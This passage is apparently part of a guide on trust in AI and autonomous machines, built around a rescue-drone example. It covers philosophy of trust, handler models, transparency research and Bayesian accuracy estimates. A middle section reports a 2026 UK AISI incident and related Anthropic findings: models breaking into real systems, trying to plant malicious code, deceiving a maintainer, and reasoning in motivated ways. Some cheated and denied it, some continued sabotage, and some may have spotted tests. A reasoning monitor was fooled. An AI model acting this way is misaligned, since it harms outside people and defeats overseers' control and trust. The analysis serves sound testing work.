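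People also rely without trusting. In one example, Sam and his partner Susan decide to stay together after she cheats on him. He doubts her constantly but refrains from checking up on her. McGeer would call this trust, but Kelsall thinks Sam trusts Susan only once the doubts subside, because otherwise his trust would be greatest just after the affair. Kelsall cites studies in which betrayed partners said they had stayed for their family or their faith. Years later, some still felt an urge to check and took it as a sign that they trusted their partner less than before the betrayal.

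Kelsall concludes that to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if you relied on them to keep it. One objection is that a belief alone doesn't leave anyone open to betrayal. If Sarah believes Anna would feed the cat but never asks her to, Anna can't let her down by not feeding it. Kelsall accepts this and says that betrayal depends on actually relying on someone, which trust makes people more inclined to do. This is a real drawback, because philosophers had been using betrayal to identify trust.

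The distinction is still useful for the drone. Suppose a commander's orders require the crew to search again every room that the drone has cleared. The commander may be convinced that the drone would do well alone, so the second search is not evidence of doubt. But this conviction may not count as trust in Kelsall's full sense, because Kelsall keeps Hawley's requirement of a commitment and the drone has made none.

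### The case against trusting machines

Ryan concludes that nobody can trust AI. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that the trustee will perform, whatever the motive. Affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, add goodwill. Normative accounts add that the trustee ought to perform and can be held responsible for failing.

All three accounts of trust involve confidence in the trustee, belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will arrive and believe that it drives well, and could be hurt if it doesn't. But AI has no emotions and bears no responsibility, so it meets only the rational account. Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, because it leaves out betrayal and the trustee's motive. Ryan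 therefore thinks the European Commission's expert group on AI was wrong to include the technology itself among the things that should be trustworthy.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which in turn depends on how trust is defined. Someone who starts from Lee and See's definition will see no reason to require a motive. Ryan's practical reason for the stricter usage is that talk of trusting AI encourages people to see it as human and draws attention away from the responsibility of those who develop and use it. Ryan considered general AI speculative in 2020, so the argument concerns narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks. Many systems now handle a wide range of tasks, but that does not by itself give them emotions or responsibility.

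*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys some philosophers' attempts to find a middle position. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues propose that simple trust is reliance without monitoring. On this view, a physician who checks a system's treatment recommendations for a while, is satisfied, and stops checking has simple trust in the system. Durán and Pozzi object that people also stop monitoring things they merely rely on. Homeowners rarely inspect their foundations, for example, and it seems strange to say that this turns their reliance into trust.

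Georg Starke and colleagues instead attribute minimal agency to AI. They borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a Berlin key that cannot be taken out of the lock until the door is locked. Because the key helps get the door locked, they count it as an agent in a weak sense, and if a key can be an agent, so can an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that so little agency is enough for responsibility, and the example seems to support them, since people would not hold the key responsible for a burglary.

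### Being counted on

Trust can also change what a person has reason to do. Jones argued in 2012 that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act as that person hopes. She also made knowing one's own limits part of trustworthiness, as Hawley did in 2019. To show why responding to others' reliance matters, Jones later imagined a world of perfectly moral and rational people who are completely transparent to one another but never act because someone is counting on them. They would be safe and could predict each other's behavior. But, as Nguyen explains, they couldn't make new plans that depended on each other's active cooperation.

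The argument against trusting machines is that being relied on gives them no reason to act. If a leader tells a tired rescuer that the rest of the crew is going upstairs because of that rescuer's report, the rescuer has a reason to look under the table again. The drone will run the same search whoever depends on it. Durán and Pozzi note that affective and normative accounts both require the trustee to be aware of the trust placed in it, and that AI systems lack this awareness. For the same reason, nobody should try therapeutic trust on a machine. Being relied on may encourage the former thief to be honest, but it won't improve a doubtful drone, and anyone relying on the drone would still be acting on doubtful reports.

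This argument is weaker for machines that take instructions in ordinary language. Such a drone might search more slowly when told that a life depends on its report. A critic could reply that the words only triggered behavior that its designers or training had put there, and a defender could ask how a rescuer's upbringing is different. The leader can leave that question open and only needs to test whether the drone's reports become more accurate when someone tells it what is at stake.

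Some people think the missing reason doesn't matter in practice. Dorsch and Deroy, for example, argue that people don't need morally trustworthy machines as long as the machines communicate how reliable they are.

### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think goodwill is the wrong thing to look for when judging whether a machine is trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive a machine's obligations from its functions. Even critics of trust in AI would distinguish a good diagnostic program from a bad one, and Simion and Kelp think this difference is enough to make one more trustworthy than the other. People can also sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that it has no goodwill does not change the answer.

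A machine can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from its history. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts benefited their owners by doing so, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have both kinds of function, since their designers meant them to cut and people keep making them because they cut. If the two functions set different standards, the etiological function takes priority.

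This rule solves a problem with applying Hawley's account to machines. Suppose a program for diagnosing cancer is "committed" to whatever its design specifies. A program designed so poorly that it can't recognize even the simplest tumors would then meet all its commitments, because it works exactly as designed, and it should be as trustworthy as a good program. Simion and Kelp can say instead that diagnostic programs exist because they find tumors, and this one doesn't. They also object to Hawley's idea that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, since a self-driving car that refused every destination would break no commitments, yet no one would call it trustworthy.

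On this account, a drone that hurries because its designers rewarded it for covering rooms is untrustworthy, as long as people keep making search drones because they find survivors. A drone made for surveying empty warehouses may be trustworthy at that task and have no obligation to find people. The account is harder to apply to new kinds of machine. The first uncrewed jets to accompany fighters into combat have no history of success, so their obligations can only come from their designers' intentions. A mistaken design does the most damage in such cases, because there is no established standard for correcting it.

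Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have the sort of commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness. They raise the doubt in a footnote and don't develop it, but it makes sense given that "ought" has two senses. A heart ought to pump in the sense that pumping is what hearts are supposed to do, yet nobody thinks a heart that stops has wronged its owner. Someone who makes a promise ought to keep it in a different sense, and deserves blame for breaking it. Simion and Kelp have shown that machines are subject to the first kind of standard, but Baier and Hawley were interested in the second.

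For Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, to trust someone is one way of treating them as a person. They use Nguyen's favorite example, a climber's belay rope, to make the opposite point, that the climber can rely on the rope but has no reason to feel betrayed by it. They don't rule out that an AI system could be a person, but they want people to be consistent about whether they treat it as one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose to make a powerful AI safe partly by preventing it from having agency and partly by making it honest. If honesty is about giving people reasons to trust, then something that is only a tool cannot be honest, and Bengio's safety case should refer to its reliability instead. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models discusses Claude much as if it were a person, which may be right or wrong but is consistent with asking for honesty.

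If a manufacturer's sales material presents a drone as a trusted partner but the contract treats it as equipment used at the buyer's own risk, the buyer should ask which description the manufacturer will stand behind.

### The people behind the machine

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust its makers. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to Margit Sutrop, and Nguyen discusses a similar one from Sanford Goldberg, who thinks that people hold designers to account when their products fail. On this view, if a phone breaks down and its owner feels betrayed, the feeling is properly directed at the company, which explains the betrayal without assuming that the phone has a mind.

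Nguyen replies with the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may have been careful and well-meaning, but a climber has to decide whether this particular rope will still hold after years of use. The same is true of a drone that has spent three hours in dust and hit two door frames. Developers also often don't understand in detail how their machine-learning systems work, so confidence in the developers isn't enough to predict how a system will behave. These are good reasons to inspect the machine as well as its maker, but they don't show that anyone but the maker could deserve moral blame for a defect.

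Philip Nickel separates these two issues. In his account, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, a physician trusts a medical AI by giving it discretion over something that matters. The physician expects the system to work as it should, but its designers are responsible for whether it does. This seems to fit the rescue leader, who gives the drone discretion over which rooms the crew will skip and wants an explanation from its makers if it misses someone.

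Joanna Bryson worries that companies could use talk of trust to escape that responsibility. A developer might blame an accident on the system's autonomy, as though the system were a colleague who had made a bad decision. Durán and Pozzi report a related worry from medicine, that people who speak of trusting AI as they speak of trusting physicians may come to think a good physician only needs to be accurate.

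### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people treat autonomous and opaque systems in medicine and war somewhat as handlers treat dogs. A trained dog is also opaque, and although it performs complex tasks reliably, it can act against its handler's wishes. Few people would call a police dog a tool, but the handler, rather than the dog, is responsible when it disobeys. Wood prefers this comparison to two others in the military literature. Comparing AI to child soldiers brings in the moral horror of using children and suggests too much unpredictability. Comparing a person and a machine to a centaur, half man and half horse, suggests that they act as one, when the concern is that the machine may do something the person did not intend.

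What a handler needs most, according to Wood, is familiarity. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Likewise, tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. Wood would therefore involve handlers throughout a system's life:

- During training, they see what data the system learns from and what mistakes it makes, and they try to trick or break it.
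- During a mission, they decide whether conditions are suitable for using it, and stop if the risk to civilians is too great.
- Afterward, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

This proposal is more practical than most in the debate. Major Search found no guidance that would help an operator distinguish a software fault from a better plan. A pilot who had watched the software make hundreds of turns in training could at least compare those with the turn it makes in the air. But familiarity may increase confidence faster than it improves predictions. Wood concedes that owners who know their pets well are not always good at predicting their behavior, and that handlers will need some technical knowledge. Wood reports no trial of the approach with machines, so it remains to be shown that handlers' gut feelings about software are reliable.

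Wood also describes limits to the comparison with dogs. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can affect many aircraft at once. Dogs err through fear or excitement, which a handler can learn to read. A machine may err because of a programming mistake, electronic jamming or training data that an enemy has corrupted, and it may give no sign of this. Its mistake is also more likely than a dog's to indicate a wider failing that someone has to fix. A dog can be sincere with its handler, but it is unclear how an AI could be.

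Attachment to a robot is a further danger, because military robots are partly meant to be lost instead of people. Wood repeats reports from bomb-disposal units of a soldier who brought in a damaged robot with tears in his eyes, asking whether the shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle shortly before the mission, so that the handler would keep the same partner even if the vehicle were lost.

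Wood thinks handlers should view AI systems as collaborators, without claiming that the systems are agents. Ryan thinks that seeing AI as a collaborator deceives people about what it is, whereas Wood thinks the greater danger is that an operator will treat an unpredictable system like a hammer. Both dangers are real, and a unit could address them together by training operators to expect surprises from the machine without encouraging them to think that it cares about them.

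### Blame, betrayal and disappointment

The dispute makes little difference to whether a crew should use a particular drone. People who think machines can be trusted will want the same test results as people who think machines can only be relied on. The dispute matters more after an accident, when people have to decide who is at fault.

Suppose the drone reports a room as empty and the crew leaves someone behind. Wood would hold the handler responsible for what the drone does, which makes it clear whom to ask. Whether it is fair depends on the cause:

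- If the designers rewarded the drone for speed and told no one, the handler had little chance of knowing, and the designers are to blame.
- If the drone had learned only from pictures of people standing up, the blame falls on the developers who chose the pictures, or on the buyer if the manufacturer had warned that the drone was unsuitable for rescue work.
- If dust had covered the camera and the handler had been trained to watch for it, the handler is to blame for acting on the report.

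The drone cannot be held responsible for any of this, so an organization that talks about trusting it should record beforehand who is responsible for the design, the choice of mission and the decision to act on a report. Otherwise, if something goes wrong, people may have no explanation except that they trusted the system.

The difference between betrayal and disappointment is clearest when no harm results. In an example from Kelsall, Sally tells Joanne a secret and Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. Joanne has betrayed Sally even though Sally loses nothing. Similarly, if a rescuer reports a room as empty without having gone in, and it happens to be empty, the leader still has a serious complaint, because the rescuer was willing to risk someone's life. If the drone briefly scans the room only from the doorway and its report happens to be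 correct, the leader has found a fault that needs repair, but resenting the drone would serve no purpose.

Operators may still feel betrayed by a machine, for the reasons Nguyen gives, and it helps to ask them what the feeling is about. A crew that treats a faulty drone like a liar may refuse to use it even after engineers have fixed the fault and tests have confirmed the repair. But people avoid liars because they may choose to lie again, and a drone can't make that choice. If the manufacturer knew about the dust and left it out of the manual, however, the crew can fairly feel betrayed by the manufacturer, and not just disappointed, because they were entitled to expect a warning.

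## Assess what the machine is trying to do

A rescue leader can ask what a drone is trying to do without first settling whether it can betray anyone. The leader can't tell from a good record, because a drone that pursues speed will look excellent in any building where a glance through the doorway is enough.

### Purpose, goal and plan

A machine's "intention" can mean the purpose its designers gave it, the goal its behavior serves, or its current plan. Assessing each requires different evidence.

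A search drone's designed purpose is what its designers intended it to do, such as find survivors. This is most of what Lee and See meant by "purpose". The evidence for it is in the specification, the contract, the manual and, if the buyer can get it, a description of what the designers rewarded during training. That description is the most useful because the reward shaped the software, while the manual only describes it.

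The pursued goal is the result that the drone's behavior keeps bringing about as the situation changes. If the designers rewarded the drone for covering rooms, that result may be coverage rather than finding people. Documents can't establish which goal the drone pursues, so someone has to test it in a situation where the two goals call for different actions.

The drone's present plan is what it is about to do, such as skip a room and come back later. A display or log can show the plan, but the plan is weak evidence of the drone's goal, because a drone trying to cover the whole area and a drone searching for people will often go through the same door next.

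When Major Search's aircraft made its inappropriate turn, he needed to know its plan, though he had no reason to doubt what its designers wanted. A buyer comparing two drones needs to know what goals each will pursue in buildings where nobody has tested it, but doesn't need their plans for the next minute.

### Goals without a mind

Ryan objects that talk of trusting AI makes machines seem human, and this objection applies equally to talk of their intentions. The objection is fair if "intention" implies feelings or responsibility, but the word also has a weaker sense that implies neither. In this sense, a machine pursues a goal if it changes its actions to reach the same result when circumstances change, and if assuming it has this goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar approach, which he called "the intentional stance".

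Suppose the leader closes a door and the drone takes the corridor instead. It could be searching for people or trying to visit every room. We can test these two explanations without deciding what the drone feels. Suppose it picks up a faint heat signal under some plaster while an unvisited room lies open next door. If it leaves for the next room every time, the goal of visiting every room predicts its behavior and the goal of finding people does not.

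In this sense even a thermostat has a goal. Saying so does no harm, since it leads nobody to blame the thermostat when the house is cold. A more serious difficulty is that any set of observations fits more than one goal. In a building of small, tidy rooms, a drone that covered rooms quickly would find everyone, so a perfect score there would not show whether its goal was to find people or to cover rooms quickly. A machine may also pursue different goals in different circumstances, in which case a useful answer has to include the circumstances.

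### What the machine is about to do

Designers can make a present plan visible. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, proposed three levels of information for a machine to give its operator. The levels follow a common account of how people keep track of a situation, by noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A drone's display might fill them in like this:

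1. **What it is doing.** The drone is on the second floor and will go to room 12 next.
2. **Why.** It is leaving out room 11 because it has detected gas there.
3. **What it expects.** It should finish the floor in six minutes, but it may not fit through the last doorway.

The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems describes the third level as covering predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. The second level would have helped the leader who saw only that the drone had skipped a room. It might also have helped Major Search, since he could already see that the aircraft was turning.

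In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels on people who played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, giving orders through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Each person completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, operators performed better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response time.

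The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so a fuller display raised trust in a machine that had not improved. That would be worrying if performance had not risen too. The rise in performance suggests that operators were better at telling good plans from bad ones, which was the purpose of the display. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) likewise reports that people matched their trust to the agent more closely as transparency increased. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) later found that adding information about uncertainty to the display did not raise trust any further. There is no reason it should, since an operator who learns that a plan is doubtful may be right to trust it less.

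All this assumes that the display matches what the machine will do. A route planner can show the same list of points it is about to fly through, so the match is nearly guaranteed. A language model's explanation of its plan is more text from the same model, so someone has to check how closely it matches what the model does.

### A friendly manner

People also judge intentions by manner. A warm, attentive colleague seems to mean well, and many philosophers, as we have seen, make goodwill a condition of trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot's manner affects trust in it. In their study, 115 people, average age 21, talked with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, instructions in the chatbot's prompt set its warmth and its competence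 to low, medium or high. Each of these 58 people talked with the chatbot under all nine combinations twice and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Change from lowest to highest competence | Change from lowest to highest warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Human-likeness | No significant effect | +1.31 |
| Perceived competence | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |

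Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Kadambi and colleagues report a standardized effect size (d) of 0.72 for competence. They don't report one for warmth, but the same calculation from their figures gives about 0.19. People noticed the changes in competence and warmth about equally (last two rows of the table), so the gap isn't due to competence being varied much more strongly. Most of the effect of competence came between the low and medium levels (1.97 points), with only 0.34 points between medium and high, so the result mainly shows that people distrust an obviously poor chatbot.

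This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a pleasant tone can't do much to make up for bad answers. Participants had nothing to lose by trusting the chatbot, though, and with real stakes tone might matter more or less. But "warmth" in this experiment meant only a friendly way of talking. The same model produced the friendly and unfriendly answers, and nothing in the experiment gave it more or less concern for anyone. People also rated the chatbot as warmer when only its competence had increased. A crew's impression that a machine means well is therefore poor evidence of the machine's goal, and a manufacturer can improve that impression by rewriting a prompt.

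### An attack that nobody had ordered

The most detailed evidence about what a machine is trying to do comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). On July 28 AISI's security staff detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

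In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

A possible defense is that the model pursued a harmless goal but was mistaken about the facts, like a soldier on maneuvers who fires at a passing farmer because he thinks the farmer is playing the enemy. The failure would then be one of knowledge, and learning the truth should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report.

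On a long task, software periodically replaces the model's working history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, saying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In others they stopped the model and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

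With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Ignorance alone can't explain this, since the summary gave the model enough information to answer correctly when asked. But it gave those answers in separate runs, so they don't prove that it had reached the same conclusion while attacking. It may not have considered the matter at all. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

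The prohibition cut the attacks from 25 runs to 3, whereas 16 clarifications about the victim had not reduced them at all. In the behavioral sense, the model seems to have been trying to complete its exercise, with some regard for explicit orders and almost none for the maintainer. Three runs in 25 is still an alarming rate of disobedience, even allowing for the researchers' point that such an order would often come directly from the operator or the system instructions rather than in a summary.

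The model's arguments were biased in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often pointed to a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Some answers even treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, when that was the actual year. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Less capable models from the same company made fewer of these arguments, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored conclusions that helped finish the task. They had no access to the training, so that explanation remains a hypothesis.

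Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would hurt someone. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

### Three models, three remedies

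A month before AISI published its findings, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four other cases in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened during exercises from one outside supplier. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope.

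In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents and stated that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. It had inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed, and it now thought the reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. To find out more, its researchers replayed the records from points shortly before the harmful actions, changed one detail at a time and counted what the models did next.

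In an incident separate from AISI's, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. The researchers replayed the incident, inserting signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to this plan. The model remarked that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11% without the signs, but it still carried on in about 45%, the same share as before. As in AISI's experiments, the evidence changed the model's remarks but had little effect on its actions.

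Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the organizers had arranged for it to take part. In replays, the model engaged with the company's system 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when a record of the company's long history was added. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of that engagement was limited to reading. When the operator added a firm note, the model did not engage with the system in any replay.

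The third case involved a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model searched other people's systems for the missing data. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to let the model end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that the target had gone.

The replays show that these three models need different treatment, though they might have seemed much alike to someone who had only a list of the break-ins. An explicit statement of what is off limits would have stopped Opus 4.7, and an honorable way to give up would probably have stopped the internal model. Mythos 5 needs more than better information, because it had good information and carried on.

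The two investigations' results for Mythos 5 seem to conflict on one point. When Anthropic inserted a line clearly stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. AISI's 16 clarifications were just as clear but had no effect. The most likely explanation is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three more of the model's own turns followed it. Nobody has run the same comparison on AISI's incident, where the model had also already acted against the maintainer.

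### How to test for a goal

These cases suggest a procedure for any machine that acts over many steps. Start by varying the situation, one feature at a time, so that the goal you hope for and the goals you fear lead to different actions. For the drone, the exercises might include these:

- **Consequences.** Put a heated dummy under the rubble in some runs and nothing in others. A drone that searches for people should spend longer where there is heat.
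- **Permission.** Forbid a stairwell that happens to be the fastest way up. Give the order at the start, and check whether the drone still obeys it twenty minutes later.
- **A way out.** Block enough doors to make the task impossible. The drone should report that it can't finish, and not that the rooms are empty.

Every test program should include an impossible task, one with no intended solution within its limits. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise of this kind that also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. A test's starting point also matters, because a model that doesn't start sabotage may still continue it. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither of two Anthropic models spontaneously began to sabotage safety research, but one of them, Mythos Preview,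 continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as an earlier model.

The next step is to compare the machine's answers with its actions. It helps to question a separate copy, so that the question doesn't disturb the run, and to ask in several ways. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in 7%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested in another set of security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

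A mismatch between what a machine says and what it does is strong evidence of a problem, but a match is weaker evidence that there is none. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor or supervisor needs evidence about the machine's actions that does not come from the machine. If a drone can't answer questions, the leader can compare its reports with its flight record, which will show whether it spent only two seconds at the door of a cluttered room.

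The last step is to give less weight to good conduct when the machine may have recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, while Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the newer models have better goals or are better at spotting tests.

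A machine sometimes also behaves well only because it lacks the opportunity to behave badly. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored zero in the same exercises. Opus 5.5's reasons for holding back were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so their scores might have differed with an easier target.

Bad conduct in a test should be discounted less than good conduct. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in a real situation, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fake, so its 32% figure may be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence. As these incidents show, models sometimes mistake the real world for a simulation, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little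 to excuse its misconduct.

A manufacturer can design even a simple drone to behave better in tests than on missions. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only then. A unit that buys search drones should therefore write some exercises itself, keep them secret from the manufacturer, and continue comparing the drones' reports with flight records from ordinary missions, where there is no test to detect.

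## Assess how well the machine knows the task

A drone that is in fact searching for people can still miss an arm under fallen plaster. So the rescue leader also has to judge its competence, meaning how often it will be right in rooms and dust like these. People judge one another's competence from experience, and early researchers on trust in machines expected operators to judge machines in much the same way.

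### Predictability, dependability and faith

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and divided a person's trust in a partner into three parts. Predictability is about the partner's particular acts, such as coming home at the promised time, and dependability is about character traits such as honesty and reliability. Faith is confidence that the partner will be caring in situations that have never come up. They expected trust to develop in that order, beginning with particular acts and ending with a future that people have no evidence about.

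The evidence for this order is weak. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel, one of the three researchers, calls the survey "seriously under-powered" by today's standards. In *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, Campbell and Camanto (2025) describe a comparison of 387 people in relationships of under six months with 460 in relationships of over five years. Trust was about equally high in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the new relationships, and the same three parts of trust appeared in both. The researchers did not follow the same couples over time, so they could have missed changes within a relationship, but nothing they found suggests that trust has to be built in stages.

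Lee (2020) recounts in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that the researcher Bonnie Muir applied the three parts to machines in 1994. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if the operator can count on it as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will cope with situations it has not yet shown it can handle. For the drone, faith would be the leader's confidence that it can search a flooded basement even though nobody has tested it in one. Muir expected the order to be the same as for couples.

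### A simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. According to Lee, the operators were six male engineering students. They had to pasteurize as much milk as possible without burning it or letting it through too cold. They controlled the heating by hand and could set the pump's flow rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers made the pump respond exactly, with a constant error or with a random error, and varied the accuracy of its flow display in the same three ways. The operators then rated the pump's competence, predictability and dependability, and their faith and overall trust in it.

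Operators' trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that made no difference to the plant's output. Distrust of one of the pump's functions spread to the other, but not to a separate automatic component in the same plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, which gave them fewer chances to notice its faults.

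Trust developed in an order that surprised the researchers. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this reversal of the expected order to what the operators had read beforehand. But a stage here only means that one rating tracked overall trust more closely than the others at that point, and six people are very few for such a comparison.

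Lee repeated the experiment twice in Japan, each time with twelve students. Dependability was the best predictor at all four measurement points in the first repetition and at three in the second, where faith was the best predictor after the last training session. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiment. Operators in the first repetition did leave the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original, but the figure in the second was only 27%. The country and the training also differed from the original, and the three ratings sometimes rose and fell together so closely that the analysis could hardly separate them. None of these orders is a sound basis for planning a unit's training.

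In Lee's second repetition, a randomly wrong display lowered operators' trust in the pump's control from about 81 to 69 out of 100, although the display had no effect on how the pump ran. A constant error in the control cut the share of milk they pasteurized from about 90% to 84% but had no significant effect on their trust in the control. The analysis covered only ten operators, so it could have missed a real effect. Still, the display result fits Muir and Moray's finding that harmless signs of incompetence reduce trust. A crew may likewise lose trust in a good drone because its map flickers, and keep trusting a poor one because its picture is sharp. Counting how often each drone is right helps to protect against this.

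### Counting correct reports

Suppose the drone has reported on ten rooms that the crew later searched, and eight of the reports were correct. A drone with a long-run success rate anywhere from 60% to 90% could easily have this record. The leader can treat that rate, *p*, as unknown and work out how plausible each possible value is.

With no information, the leader might start by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting those eight correct and two wrong reports, in the order they came, is *p*⁸(1 − *p*)². Multiplying the flat starting curve by this expression gives a new curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls on both sides.

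This curve is a beta distribution, which is defined by two numbers. The flat start is Beta(1, 1). Each correct report adds 1 to the first number and each wrong report adds 1 to the second, so the leader now has Beta(9, 3). The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, 9/12 or 0.75, which is also the probability that the next report will be correct. It is lower than the observed rate of 0.8 because the flat start has the same effect on the mean as one earlier correct report and one earlier wrong report.

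The spread of the curve matters as much as its mean. After 8 correct reports in 10, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 48% and 94%. After 80 in 100, the distribution is Beta(81, 21), with a mean of about 79%. The 95% range narrows to about 71% to 87%, roughly a third as wide with ten times as many trials. A manufacturer that advertises "80% accuracy" without giving the number of trials could be describing either record.

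The starting point matters when there are few trials. A leader who has seen similar drones do well might start from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9. After 8 correct reports in 10, that leader's estimate would be 0.85 instead of 0.75. After 80 in 100 it would be 0.81 instead of 0.79, so the two leaders would nearly agree.

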